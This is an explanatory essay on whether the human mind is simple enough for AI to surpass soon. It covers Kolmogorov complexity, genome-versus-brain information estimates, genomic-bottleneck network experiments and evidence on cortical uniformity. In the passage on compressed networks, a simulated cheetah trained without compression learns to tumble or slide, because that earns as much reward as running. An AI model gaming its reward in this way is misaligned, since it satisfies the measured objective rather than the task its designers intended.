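# Is human cognition simple enough for AI to exceed it across the board soon?

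## The question and where it came from

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science have long disagreed about how complicated human thought is, and so about how much of it people must understand before they can build a machine to match it. Douglas Hofstadter, a professor of cognitive science at Indiana University who won a Pulitzer Prize for his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, believed for most of his career that machines with human-level minds were centuries away. In 2023 he told Amy Jo Kim, in the podcast episode *Doug Hofstadter*, that the mind might not be as "impenetrably complex" as he had imagined. Some researchers go further and conclude that machines could soon pass human ability in every field, without a deep theory of intelligence.

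### What changed Hofstadter's mind

Hofstadter learned to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program. He saw AI as the attempt to make rigid systems act fluidly, and he told Kim that the goal had seemed "infinitely far away". But he never doubted that a machine could think in principle. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that many readers of Hofstadter's book came away believing that the secret of intelligence lay in "strange loops", structures through which a system refers to itself.

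Computers then began to do tasks that Hofstadter had thought out of their reach. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, although Hofstadter had once predicted that only a generally intelligent program would play that well. Other programs beat some of the best Go players. Machine translation also improved, but he remained skeptical of it for a long time. In the Quartz interview *Douglas Hofstadter on why AI is far from intelligent*, he denied that a computer could translate literature as well as a person without real thinking, because "the world is far too complex". According to James Somers's New Yorker article *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking* (2025), Hofstadter's skepticism ended with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023.

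One technical fact surprised him in particular. Signals pass through such a model in one direction only, from input to output, and he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of that. (The model does read back each word it has produced before it produces the next. Aaronson regards this as ordinary feedback and not as self-reference.)

He described the new view as a feeling, qualified it with "maybe," and based it on what machines could do rather than on any discovery about the brain. Part of him thought people would be eclipsed in five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea.

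He has not retracted it since. In June 2025 he told John Horgan, in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that he was still very frightened and that an explosion of machine intelligence was "very possible". He gave no date, but he recalled an essay from about 1993 on who "we" would be in 2493. He had later changed the year in its title to 2093, and now he wondered about 2033. That November Somers quoted him as calling what the systems do "very much like thinking", if somewhat alien.

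In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus reprinted a letter from Hofstadter to a reader who had sent him chatbot passages about machine consciousness. Hofstadter called the passages glib and empty, with nothing in them like "genuine thinking". This is in tension with his 2023 argument that if a system's words have meaning, then it has ideas, and so thinking, and so some degree of consciousness. But in the letter he was judging what chatbots write about their own inner lives, and he did not lower his estimate of what they can do or raise his estimate of how complex the mind is.

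### Description length and learning

"Complex" needs a definition before anyone can test such a view. Computer scientists have a precise one. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints the object in full:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program and |p| is its length in bits. Switching to another computer changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x. One line of code prints a million zeros, so their description length is tiny. A million coin tosses have a description length of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results can reproduce it.

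No general method can compute K, so people can only lower its upper bound by finding shorter programs. Finding a short program for something proves that it is simple, but a search can fail even when a short program exists. How complicated something looks doesn't show how complex it is either. Hillis (1988) gives the example of water, whose molecules follow comparatively simple rules of interaction but produce snowflakes, whirlpools and the sudden change to steam.

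Learning complicates the picture, and a small example shows how. Take a telephone directory with a million entries, each a random seven-digit number. The numbers alone need about 23 million bits. Yet a program that learns the directory fits in three lines:

```
table = {}
for name, number in examples:
    table[name] = number
```

These 65 characters take up about 520 bits, not counting the programming language that runs them. They are a learning algorithm, the procedure a system uses to change itself in response to experience. The filled table is the learned content, what the system holds afterwards, and its description is about 45,000 times as long as the program's. All the extra length came from the examples. In general, if a learning algorithm L turns experience e into a final state s, then K(s) is at most K(L) + K(e), plus a small overhead. So an adult mind may need an enormous description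 even if the rules by which an infant learns can be described briefly.

The directory program only memorises. Given every product of two numbers from 0 to 999, it would store a million results, about 20 million bits, and still have no answer for 1,000 × 2. A better learner would find the rule for multiplying, which would let it store far less and answer questions it had never seen. Somers cites the writer Ted Chiang's point that the best way to compress a huge file of arithmetic examples is to write a calculator. Aaronson thinks language models have vindicated the old idea behind this, that intelligence is a matter of prediction, which is in turn a matter of compression.

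### Neural networks and training

Almost all the systems in this debate are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable connection strengths, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the answer on. Programmers choose how to arrange the units, and training sets the weights.

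A network with a single weight is enough to show the method. Its output is w times its input, and suppose it should give 6 when the input is 2. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of that error as w changes, 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The slope is negative, so raising w will reduce the error. Training moves w against the slope by a small fraction of its size, say 0.05, which gives 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8. The next output is 3.6, the next weight is 2.28, and further steps bring w arbitrarily close to 3, even though no programmer wrote that number into the program.

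This is called gradient descent, and Somers compares it to a hiker who gets from a mountaintop to a valley by always stepping downhill. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland were among those who developed such networks in the 1980s as models of the mind. Many AI researchers doubted that the networks could handle real problems, but as they grew, they outperformed methods that people had written whole dissertations on.

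A language model is a very large network first trained to predict text. Training compares its predictions of the next word or piece of a word with what actually follows, and adjusts its weights accordingly. Further training usually teaches it to answer questions, reason and act. DeepSeek, an openly available model, was trained on many terabytes of text but takes up one six-hundredth of that space, so it cannot have stored the text word for word.

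The rule that adjusts the network's weights is its learning algorithm, and the weights hold what it has learned. Engineers can read the rule line by line, but they have only partly decoded the weights, for instance by finding groups of units that become active for a particular concept.

### Three claims that often run together

Hofstadter's remarks in 2023 moved quickly from one idea to another. He began with the success of one-way networks, went on to the complexity of the mind, and ended with how often people forget things, confuse them and contradict themselves. That is three claims, and much of the wider debate mixes them in the same way:

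(a) The brain's design has a short description. "Design" here means whatever is in place before learning, including the learning algorithm.

(b) Human performance is itself simple. What people do when they judge, choose or solve problems has a short description.

(c) Engineers can produce human-level ability without a theory of how it works.

Even if the brain's design took billions of bits to write down and every human skill worked on its own principle, a big enough network with enough records of what people do might still acquire those skills, even though its makers understood neither the brain nor the network. Chess offers a small example of this. In a 2013 profile, *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, excerpted by Longreads, Hofstadter complained that Deep Blue's excellent play revealed nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. He meant this as a reason not to bother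 with such machines, but it also suggests that machines can win without anyone learning how people play.

In *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, the neuroscience blogger Neuroskeptic (2026) distinguishes explanations that show something is simpler than it seemed from those that don't. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, seemed to hold a conversation but mostly repeated what people typed, with small changes of wording. Researchers who look inside modern models, however, find as much complexity as the behaviour suggests, so the models' success is poor evidence that the behaviour was simple all along. It does show what training can do, which has surprised even specialists. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell says in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* that she "never would've dreamed" that training on human-made language and images could get this far.

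How much evidence a working machine provides about the brain depends on how alike the two are. The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada argues, in Mindscape's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), that language models think more like humans than people suppose. If so, a short recipe for training a model is some evidence of a short recipe for the brain. If the models reach similar results in a different way, their success supports only the claim that people can build them without a theory of cognition. Models and humans differ greatly in at least the amount of language they need. Somers reports an estimate that GPT-4 was trained on trillions of words, while a child needs a few million to become fluent.

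The other combinations are possible too. A short design may exist without anyone finding it, because there are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, a number with about 300 digits, which is too many to try. A complicated machine may also do simple things. For example, a person, who would take a very long description, can add two numbers, a task that takes a very short one.

None of the three claims shows when AI will exceed human cognition, or that it will do so in everything. Michael Nielsen's *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, leans towards yes but still endorses the mathematician Jack Schwartz's remark that some of the developments people were promising might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". An AI with a short design might need decades of experience in a body before it became wise. AI might easily beat people at forecasting but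 find it hard to beat them at raising children. And an AI trained on records of human work might reach the level of those records but not exceed it.

### The case that thought is too varied

Many people find it implausible from the start that human cognition is simple enough for AI to exceed it across the board soon. Within an hour a person may follow a joke, fix a tap, notice that a friend is hurt and decide how to vote, and these acts seem to have nothing in common. A physics student in Hofstadter's dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981) tells a friend that AI's advocates "have far underestimated the human mind". For a long time the history of AI supported the student's view, since programs that mastered one task could do nothing else.

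Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, theorized that the mind is a society of many small, simple processes, each different from the others. "The trick is that there is no trick," he wrote. He pointed to the brain's hundreds of regions, which have their own architectures and are often tied to particular mental activities. Natural selection could have added such mechanisms one by one in response to unrelated pressures, in which case no single principle would underlie them all.

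Nielsen answers with an example from the history of science. Stars, planets and comets move in such different ways that hoping for one law to cover them would have seemed foolish in the sixteenth century, yet Newton's law of gravitation covered them all, and the tides as well. Different brain regions might likewise grow out of shared principles. But this reply selects cases where unification worked. Somers recalls that in the 1990s billions of dollars went into sequencing human DNA on the assumption that the sequence might solve cancer and hereditary disease, but biologists then found that DNA was only part of the explanation. Nielsen himself does not expect anyone to write an intelligent program in under a thousand lines.

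Part of the dispute goes away once we separate what the mind has learned from the algorithm it learns with. What an adult mind has learned may be endlessly varied even if the algorithm that learned it is simple. That does not answer Minsky, though, because he thought the machinery itself was varied. Answering him requires evidence about how much structure the brain has before learning starts and whether one region can take over another's work.

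### The argument, premise by premise

The full case for believing that AI will soon outdo people at everything needs six premises.

1. The brain's design has a short description, far shorter than that of an adult brain.
2. One general way of learning does most of the brain's work, with little help from special-purpose mechanisms.
3. Human performance proves modest when researchers measure it. People handle little information per second, and simple rules match much of their judgement.
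4. Engineers can therefore reach human-level ability by search and training, without a theory of how the result works.
5. Nothing holds machines at the human level. They can go on gaining from more computation, data and weights, which a brain inside a skull cannot.
6. The gains extend to every kind of intellectual work, including work that nobody knows how to score, and they will arrive within years.

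Conclusion: AI systems will soon exceed people across the board, which comes close to what researchers call superintelligence.

The "therefore" in the fourth premise is too strong. A simple brain makes it more likely that training will succeed but doesn't guarantee it, and training could succeed even if Minsky was right about the brain. This limits how much the question depends on neuroscience. If machines demonstrably reach human ability, that will remain true even if the brain turns out to be a complicated mix of special mechanisms.

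The argument depends on its last two premises more than people usually recognize. A reader can accept that the brain is simple and that training works, and still doubt that a system raised on human writing will surpass the people who wrote it, or that success in mathematics will carry over to running a company. These doubts concern machines, tasks and dates, so measuring the brain's complexity cannot settle them.

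## How much information the genome gives the brain

People who think that the brain's design has a short description usually start from the size of the human genome. A child grows from one fertilised egg, and the DNA in that egg holds most of what the child inherits. DNA is a string of chemical letters of four kinds. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, counting each base pair once because either letter determines the other. Picking one letter out of four takes 2 bits, so the genome can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes.

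An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them. A list of the wiring would have to identify the neuron at the far end of every connection, and identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits.

Genome: 3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits

Wiring: 10¹⁴ connections × log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 10¹⁴ × 36 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

Wiring ÷ genome ≈ 600,000

Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, does the same calculation in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) with a round 100 billion neurons. He puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, slightly above what his own numbers give. Two adjustments would change the figure, but the gap would stay enormous with either. Recording the strength of each connection, which he leaves out, would add a few bits per connection. The order in which a neuron's thousand or so targets are listed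 doesn't matter, and a code that exploited this would save about 9 bits per connection.

Some animals have genomes large enough to specify all their neural wiring. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a grid recording which of them connect to which takes about 90,000 bits. Its genome holds about 200 million bits (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*), enough to list the wiring some 2,000 times. Within an inbred strain, the wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next.

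The human genome has no room for a list of every connection in the brain, so it must contain rules for growing and adjusting one. Such rules can be very short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire up a simple grid of any size. Growing nerve fibres can also find their targets by chemical markers on the surface of other cells. Zador adds a rule that is an instruction to learn: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. This rule fits in one sentence, although the resulting network might have millions of weights.

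The counting argument leaves open how regular the brain's wiring is. If the wiring were a perfect grid, the genome could specify every connection. Any detail that no short rule can generate must come from chance during growth or from experience.

### Why the estimates differ

Published comparisons of the brain's wiring with the genome give ratios from a few hundred thousand to half a billion, because people count different things on both sides. In *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil cut the genome from 800 million bytes to 23 million by removing redundant DNA, such as a sequence called ALU that recurs hundreds of thousands of times. He noted that the result was smaller than Microsoft Word. He also estimated that the brain's wiring data was a million times greater than the information in the genome. That factor only makes sense for the uncompressed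 genome, where it allows 64 bits per connection. With the 23-million-byte version, it would allow fewer than 2 bits per connection, too few to specify where a connection goes.

By 2010 Kurzweil had changed his estimate of the compressed genome to 50 million bytes, and he attributed half of that to the brain. He described the compression as lossless. But copies of ALU differ slightly from one another, so anyone who keeps one copy and discards the rest is assuming that the differences don't matter.

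In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen started from the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees, which he took to be 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. He assigned half of it to the brain for the sake of argument, since nobody knows the true share. English text carries about 1 bit per letter, so the brain's 125 million bits are equivalent to about 25 million words, or thirty King James Bibles. For the wiring, he allowed ten numbers per connection, which comes to about 70 quadrillion bits. His figure for the wiring is about 19 times Zador's and his figure for the genetic information is about one forty-eighth of Zador's, which together account for the whole difference between their ratios.

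| Estimate | Genetic information | Wiring | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zador | about 6 billion bits, the whole genome | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits | about 600,000 |
| Shuvaev and colleagues | about a billion bits, the whole genome in round numbers | 10¹⁵ bits, for the cortex alone | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Kurzweil in Edge | 6.4 billion bits, or 184 million without repeats | not stated separately | 1 million |
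| Nielsen | 125 million bits, half the human–chimpanzee difference | 7 × 10¹⁶ bits | about 500 million |

Unlike the others, Nielsen was also measuring how much information it would take to turn a chimpanzee's brain into a human one, which would be useful only to someone who already had the chimpanzee's brain. He guessed that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in the difference between the two, but admitted that the human brain might be only a minor upgrade. Zador leans towards the second view. He knows of no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks, and he suspects that once someone had built a mouse's intelligence, human intelligence would be a small step. If he is right, the DNA that humans share with other mammals belongs in the count, and 125 million bits is too low.

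Geneticists have revised the human–chimpanzee difference as well. The first chimpanzee genome paper, in 2005, found differences in 1.23% of the 2.4 billion letters that could be lined up. *MUMmer4*, a later paper on genome-comparison software, found 1.93% across 2.78 billion. Both percentages leave out the stretches that don't line up. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) reported nearly gapless genomes for six ape species and found that 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape genome has no simple one-to-one match. For a human and a chimpanzee, even the highest of those percentages would raise Nielsen's 250 million bits only to about 1.6 billion. Much of the additional DNA is repetitive, so it can be described in fewer bits than its size suggests.

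### How tight the limit is

The genome sets an upper limit on the description length of the brain's design:

K(design) ≤ 6 × 10⁹ bits + K(whatever reads the genome)

The true figure could be far lower. Much of our DNA serves other organs or has no known function, and a bigger genome doesn't make an animal more intelligent. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours. A machine also doesn't need to copy every detail of the brain to match what it does, and Nielsen allows that most of his 125 million bits might be fine-tuning.

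Still, 750 million bytes is a lot of design. Kurzweil equated 25 million bytes with a million lines of code, and at that rate the whole genome equals 30 million lines. In Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s ‘Different Path’ to Artificial General Intelligence*, the programmer John Carmack puts the Chrome web browser, a complex program, at 20 to 30 million lines. The brain's design is short compared with the finished brain, but it may be as long as the largest programs people write.

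The amount of information needed to read the genome is harder to estimate. Kolmogorov complexity can differ between programming languages by a constant, and for a single object that constant may outweigh everything else. A person could define a language in which the one-letter program "b" prints a complete human brain. The genome is also a program in an odd language, which only a living egg cell in a womb can run.

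A fair comparison must also count the simulator of the cell and its chemistry that an ordinary computer would need to run the genome. Nobody has written one, so its length is unknown, but it would have to be more than a million billion bits long to make up the difference between the genome and the wiring list. That is very unlikely, because the same cellular machinery also grows livers, so the simulator would need no special information about brains.

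### Kurzweil, Myers and the growing brain

In August 2010 the press reported that Kurzweil had said people would reverse-engineer the brain within a decade, and that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate it. The biologist PZ Myers replied in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the genome doesn't contain the brain's design. He argued that the genome is only the data, and that the program is the development of the whole organism, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which he estimated would come to about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's scheme. Biologists had to find out what RHEB does by experiment, because it acts through several other proteins and they couldn't work out its function from its amino acids alone.

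This is a strong argument against trying to derive a brain from its DNA. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed doing that, and that he had said two decades, not one. He had used the genome only to show that the brain's design is less complex than people think. Myers's examples are weak evidence against that narrower claim, because interactions can make a system very hard to predict without adding to its description length. If chemistry follows fixed rules, then the genome, those rules and the starting state of the egg determine, apart from chance, what the proteins will do together. Predicting the result takes an enormous amount of computation, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time.

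In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) argued by analogy that nobody would count the transistors in an Intel chip and conclude that operating systems and computer games contain very little information. He is right that the size of an initial specification doesn't limit the complexity of what develops from it if more information is added along the way. Programmers add that information to software, so the analogy supports Myers only to the extent that something outside the genome also supplies the brain with information.

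Kurzweil limited his claim to the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist Steven Novella objected that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, binocular vision develops only with the use of both eyes, and the language areas need exposure to speech. Novella also rejected Kurzweil's point that the brain repeats a few modules billions of times, because each copy has its own meaningful pattern of connections to the rest of the brain and the body.

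Novella is right that there is no clear starting point, but the limit K(s) ≤ K(L) + K(e) doesn't require one. The e stands for experience, which includes everything the senses deliver, whether in the womb or at school. Most of what Novella lists is available to any child. Nobody has to design light or gravity, and an engineer can let a machine learn from them by supplying recordings or giving it a body.

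Culture adds much more information. An adult who can do long division or read a contract relies on methods that other people worked out over thousands of years and that aren't in the DNA. The genome therefore doesn't limit what an educated adult knows. People have written down so much of their culture that machines can learn much of it from the same texts, but this is harder for skills that people pass on by demonstration and practice.

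Chance is the remaining source. Kurzweil himself says that the brain's wiring plan includes a great deal of randomness. Random detail takes many bits to describe exactly, as with the million coin tosses, but only someone copying a particular brain would need to describe it. A machine that only has to work as well as a brain can use its own random details.

### A small genome can still carry skills

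Although the genome is small, Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from it and not from clever learning. A colt walks within hours of birth, and young spiders are ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups reared by a mother of another of these species still dig like their biological parents.

His explanation is evolutionary. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a rival starts at 50% and takes a month to catch up. If both end up equal, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and it breeds sooner. Learning is an advantage when the environment changes too fast for evolution to keep up, or when it eventually leads to better performance. Innate ability and learning often work together. Rat pups start forming a mental map the first time they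 explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but the map's contents depend on where they have been.

That does not explain how so little DNA can hold particular skills. Wiring each neuron to its neighbours will not produce a brain that can spin a web. Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, call the mismatch between genome and brain a "genomic bottleneck" and tested whether artificial networks could pass skills through one.

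The researchers used two networks, a large one to do the task and a small one to act as its genome. Each unit in the large network has a binary label, which stands in for the chemical markers on a real neuron. The small network takes the labels of two units and returns the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces all the weights of the large network. To train the small network, the researchers first trained the large one briefly on its task, then adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could, and replaced the large network's weights with this approximation. They repeated these steps 500 times for handwritten digits, then tested the large network with the weights the small one had generated, without further training.

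| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Result without further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct (98% for an ordinary trained network, 10% by chance) |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Sorting colour images into ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct (89% for an ordinary trained network, 10% by chance) |
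| Playing the video game BeamRider | 3.3 million | up to about 3,500-fold | close to the fully trained level |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | not stated here | 4.9-fold | close to the fully trained level |

Shuffling the generated weights in the digit network reduced its score to chance, so its skill depended on which weight went where. The small network that generated the weights behind the 94% score had only 1,973 adjustable numbers. At 32 bits each, they total about 63,000 bits, and the human genome could hold about 95,000 sets that size.

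Compression sometimes improved the behaviour too. Without it, the simulated cheetah often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. With compression, the cheetah ran normally, and its networks adapted much faster when the researchers raised gravity by half. In the image tests, the small network had 92 times fewer parameters than the full one. Transferring what the full network had learned to a new task, reading house numbers, worked just as well through the small network as by copying all the weights.

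The compressed networks started at a higher level but learned no faster than the others. The "genome" of a network that recognised digits slightly slowed the learning of a new task, recognising items of clothing, as if the network first had to unlearn the digits.

These experiments show that a short set of wiring rules can encode a specific skill, but on a far smaller scale than the human brain. The largest compression was about 3,500-fold, while the gap between human wiring and the human genome is 600,000-fold, and the tasks were far simpler than anything an animal has to do to survive. The method also writes learned weights back into the genome, which biological evolution cannot do. Shuvaev and colleagues reply that the net effect is similar, because natural selection favours animals that learn a useful behaviour quickly and can gradually make that behaviour innate.

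If evolution has already stored knowledge in the genome, comparing a child with an untrained network is misleading. Zador describes two nested loops, with evolution working across generations and learning within a single life. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both, which may partly explain why language models need so much more text than children do. Zador also argued that a machine would have to share the brain's design principles to match human abilities. In 2019 he wrote that artificial networks came nowhere near a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language models have since far surpassed a four-year-old in language and much reasoning without anything like an animal's inherited wiring, so his argument about design principles now looks weak.

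### Short training code and large weights

An AI system's code is small relative to its trained model, in roughly the same proportion as the genome is to the brain. John Carmack, a video game developer who later founded a company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system that can learn any task a human can, told Dallas Innovates in 2023 that the source code for AGI would be "a few tens of thousands of lines of code", which one person could write. He pointed out that the core code of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, is only thousands of lines long, while the trained model has, by his figure, about 160 billion weights. Even with 10,000 lines of code and just 16 bits per weight, the weights take up over a million times as many bits as the code. The extra information came from the training text, just as the telephone directory's came from its entries.

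Carmack also cites the genome, but his figure for it is far larger than his estimate of tens of thousands of lines of code. He puts the brain's share of our DNA at about 40 million bytes, which would be 1.6 million lines at 25 bytes each. His estimate could still be right if DNA stores information inefficiently, and he does say that it is "not tightly coded". It could also be right if a machine can learn much of what an animal inherits. The code of existing AI systems is better evidence for his estimate than the genome is.

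*The code for AGI will be simple* (Clark, 2022) gave an earlier version of Carmack's estimate. Telmo Menezes replied that a few lines of modern code draw on decades of other people's work, and asked how many lines there are in the Linux kernel. His objection is a practical version of the reference language problem. Carmack accepts that AI programs run on a large framework of other software. But an operating system contains no information about how to think, and counting all of it makes little difference. Another 30 million lines, as many as in Chrome, would come to less than 1/400 of the number of bits in GPT-3's weights.

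A more serious difficulty is finding the short program, since there are 2^125,000,000 possible texts of the length that Nielsen assigns to the human brain. Without any theory, evolution found one that works, but it took hundreds of millions of years and, by Zador's estimate, quadrillions of animals. *Complex computation from developmental priors* notes that researchers had not systematically reproduced evolution's success in discovering powerful network designs. Even Carmack, who is confident that the code is short, thought in 2023 that about half a dozen insights were still missing.

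Engineers have some advantages over evolution. They don't need to find the brain's own program, because many others may work as well, and they can use gradient descent to calculate which way to adjust millions of weights at once. Zador expects that artificial evolution could be much faster than natural evolution. How much engineers still have to find depends on what the genome encodes. Its 750 million bytes could hold one powerful way of learning and many details about how to build cells, or they could hold thousands of separate mechanisms that each took evolution a long time to discover. We can't tell which from the number of bytes alone.

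## One general learning algorithm or many specialised mechanisms

Researchers have to study the brain to find out whether people inherit one general way of learning or many specialised mechanisms. Most of the evidence comes from the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet that language, planning and detailed vision depend on. Its regions for seeing, hearing, touch, movement and speech are in roughly the same places in every adult.

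One hypothesis is that all these regions begin with much the same learning algorithm and come to differ mainly because they receive different signals. The opposing hypothesis is that evolution built different machinery for different jobs. Neither side thinks a newborn's brain is blank, and *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay that favours the general algorithm, treats the dispute as being about how much of the mind's task-specific machinery comes from the genome and how much a person acquires by learning.

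### How alike the cortex is

*The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) describes how, in the 1950s, the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered fine electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that receives signals from the skin and joints. When the electrode went straight down, almost every cell on its path responded to the same spot on the body and the same kind of stimulus, such as pressure on the skin or the turning of a joint. When it went in at 45 degrees, the spot shifted gradually. Mountcastle concluded that the cells form vertical columns at most half a millimetre wide. The idea met so much skepticism that his co-workers asked not to be named as authors.

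In 1978 Mountcastle extended it to the whole neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex", or inherently sensory about the sensory regions. Working out the local circuit in one region would therefore reveal a great deal about the others. Mountcastle claimed only that the regions process signals in a similar way. The entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins called this a "common algorithm" in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, which helped to spread the idea among AI researchers.

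Anatomy gives the idea some support. In *Brain Mechanisms of Vision*, Hubel and Wiesel (1979) estimated that about 100,000 neurons lie beneath each square millimetre of cortex and noted that any one layer looks much the same from place to place. *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power* (2024) reports a pattern of electrical activity across the layers that recurs throughout the primate cortex. *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* reviews connection-by-connection reconstructions of small blocks of mouse cortex and finds that their many similarities strongly support a repeated circuit.

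There are many exceptions too. Early studies counted 80 to 120 neurons in a cylinder 0.03 millimetres wide in several regions and species, and about 270 in the primary visual cortex of primates. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* reports that later work has not confirmed this uniformity. In monkeys, for example, one common type of neuron has larger and more branched input fibres the further forward it lies from the primary visual cortex. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, point out that the standard diagram of the repeated circuit is based on the primary visual cortex, whose layers are unusually dense and distinct. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* defends a repeated circuit only for sensory cortex, because there is evidence that frontal cortex computes differently. The column itself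 is also in doubt. Haueis quotes a 2005 review in which Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reported "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function".

Anatomy couldn't settle the question anyway. Two memory chips look the same under a microscope whether they store music or tax records, and an engineer can give one part of a network more units than another without changing how it learns. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, argues that differences in the cortex's anatomy likewise needn't mean different algorithms. Some evolutionarily older parts of the cortex have three layers instead of six, but one kind of tissue changes gradually into the other. A program that sorts lists can't be turned into one that solves logic puzzles through small changes that each leave a useful program, so Byrnes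 concludes that both kinds of cortex run the same algorithm with different settings. That is plausible, but a gradual change in anatomy need not mean a gradual change in what the tissue computes.

### What the rewired ferrets could see

A more direct test is to give a brain region input it doesn't normally receive and see what develops. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur did this with newborn ferrets in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000). Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay station with separate parts for vision and hearing. When the ferrets were one day old, the researchers cut the hearing part off from its usual input and removed the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the hearing part of the thalamus, which passed their signals to the auditory cortex through connections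 the researchers had left intact.

In a normal visual cortex, most neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle. Neurons that prefer the same angle sit together in patches, which are arranged like slices of a pie around points called pinwheels. In adulthood, the rewired ferrets had a rougher version of this arrangement in their auditory cortex. Individual neurons were as sharply tuned to angle as those in normal visual cortex, but the patches were larger and less regular, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre instead of 4.5.

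The wiring within the auditory cortex had also changed. When the researchers injected a tracer at one point, it labelled about 12 separate patches of connected neurons, the same number as in visual cortex, compared with 4 in normal auditory cortex. An earlier study of ferrets with the same surgery, *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1990), found a two-dimensional map of visual space in the animals' auditory cortex, which normally contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequency.

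The ferrets could use this input, though not very well. Researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond one way to sounds and another way to lights. When a light then appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets responded as they did to other lights. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, but they saw less sharply through the rewired pathway than through the normal one. Nielsen warns in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* that such tests covered only gross aspects of vision, and he regards the ferrets as limited evidence for common principles.

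The experiments show that signals from the eyes can organise a piece of cortex for vision, but not that signals organise visual cortex on their own in a normal brain. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that neurons tuned to angle also develop in animals that have never seen anything because researchers sewed their eyelids shut. The rougher map might mean that auditory cortex has some structure of its own that visual signals can't override, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that its flexibility has limits. But the input was different too, since most of it came from a different class of retinal cells than the ones that feed visual cortex.

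Hearing and sight are both senses, so swapping them is only indirect evidence about language or planning. Some human cases broaden the evidence a little. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* cites brain scans of blind people who navigate by clicking and listening for echoes. They process the echoes largely in what would otherwise be visual cortex.

### More neurons of the same kinds

If the brain relies mostly on a few learning algorithms, evolution could have made people clever mainly by growing more of the tissue that runs those algorithms. Neuron counts fit this account. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found that the human brain has 86 billion neurons, close to the roughly 93 billion they would expect in any primate brain of 1.5 kilograms. A rodent brain of that weight would have only about 12 billion, because rodent neurons take up more room as the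 brain gets bigger.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, describe how the human cortex became twice the size of the chimpanzee's within about six million years. The cells that give rise to cortical neurons multiplied more, which produced more copies of existing kinds of neuron rather than new kinds.

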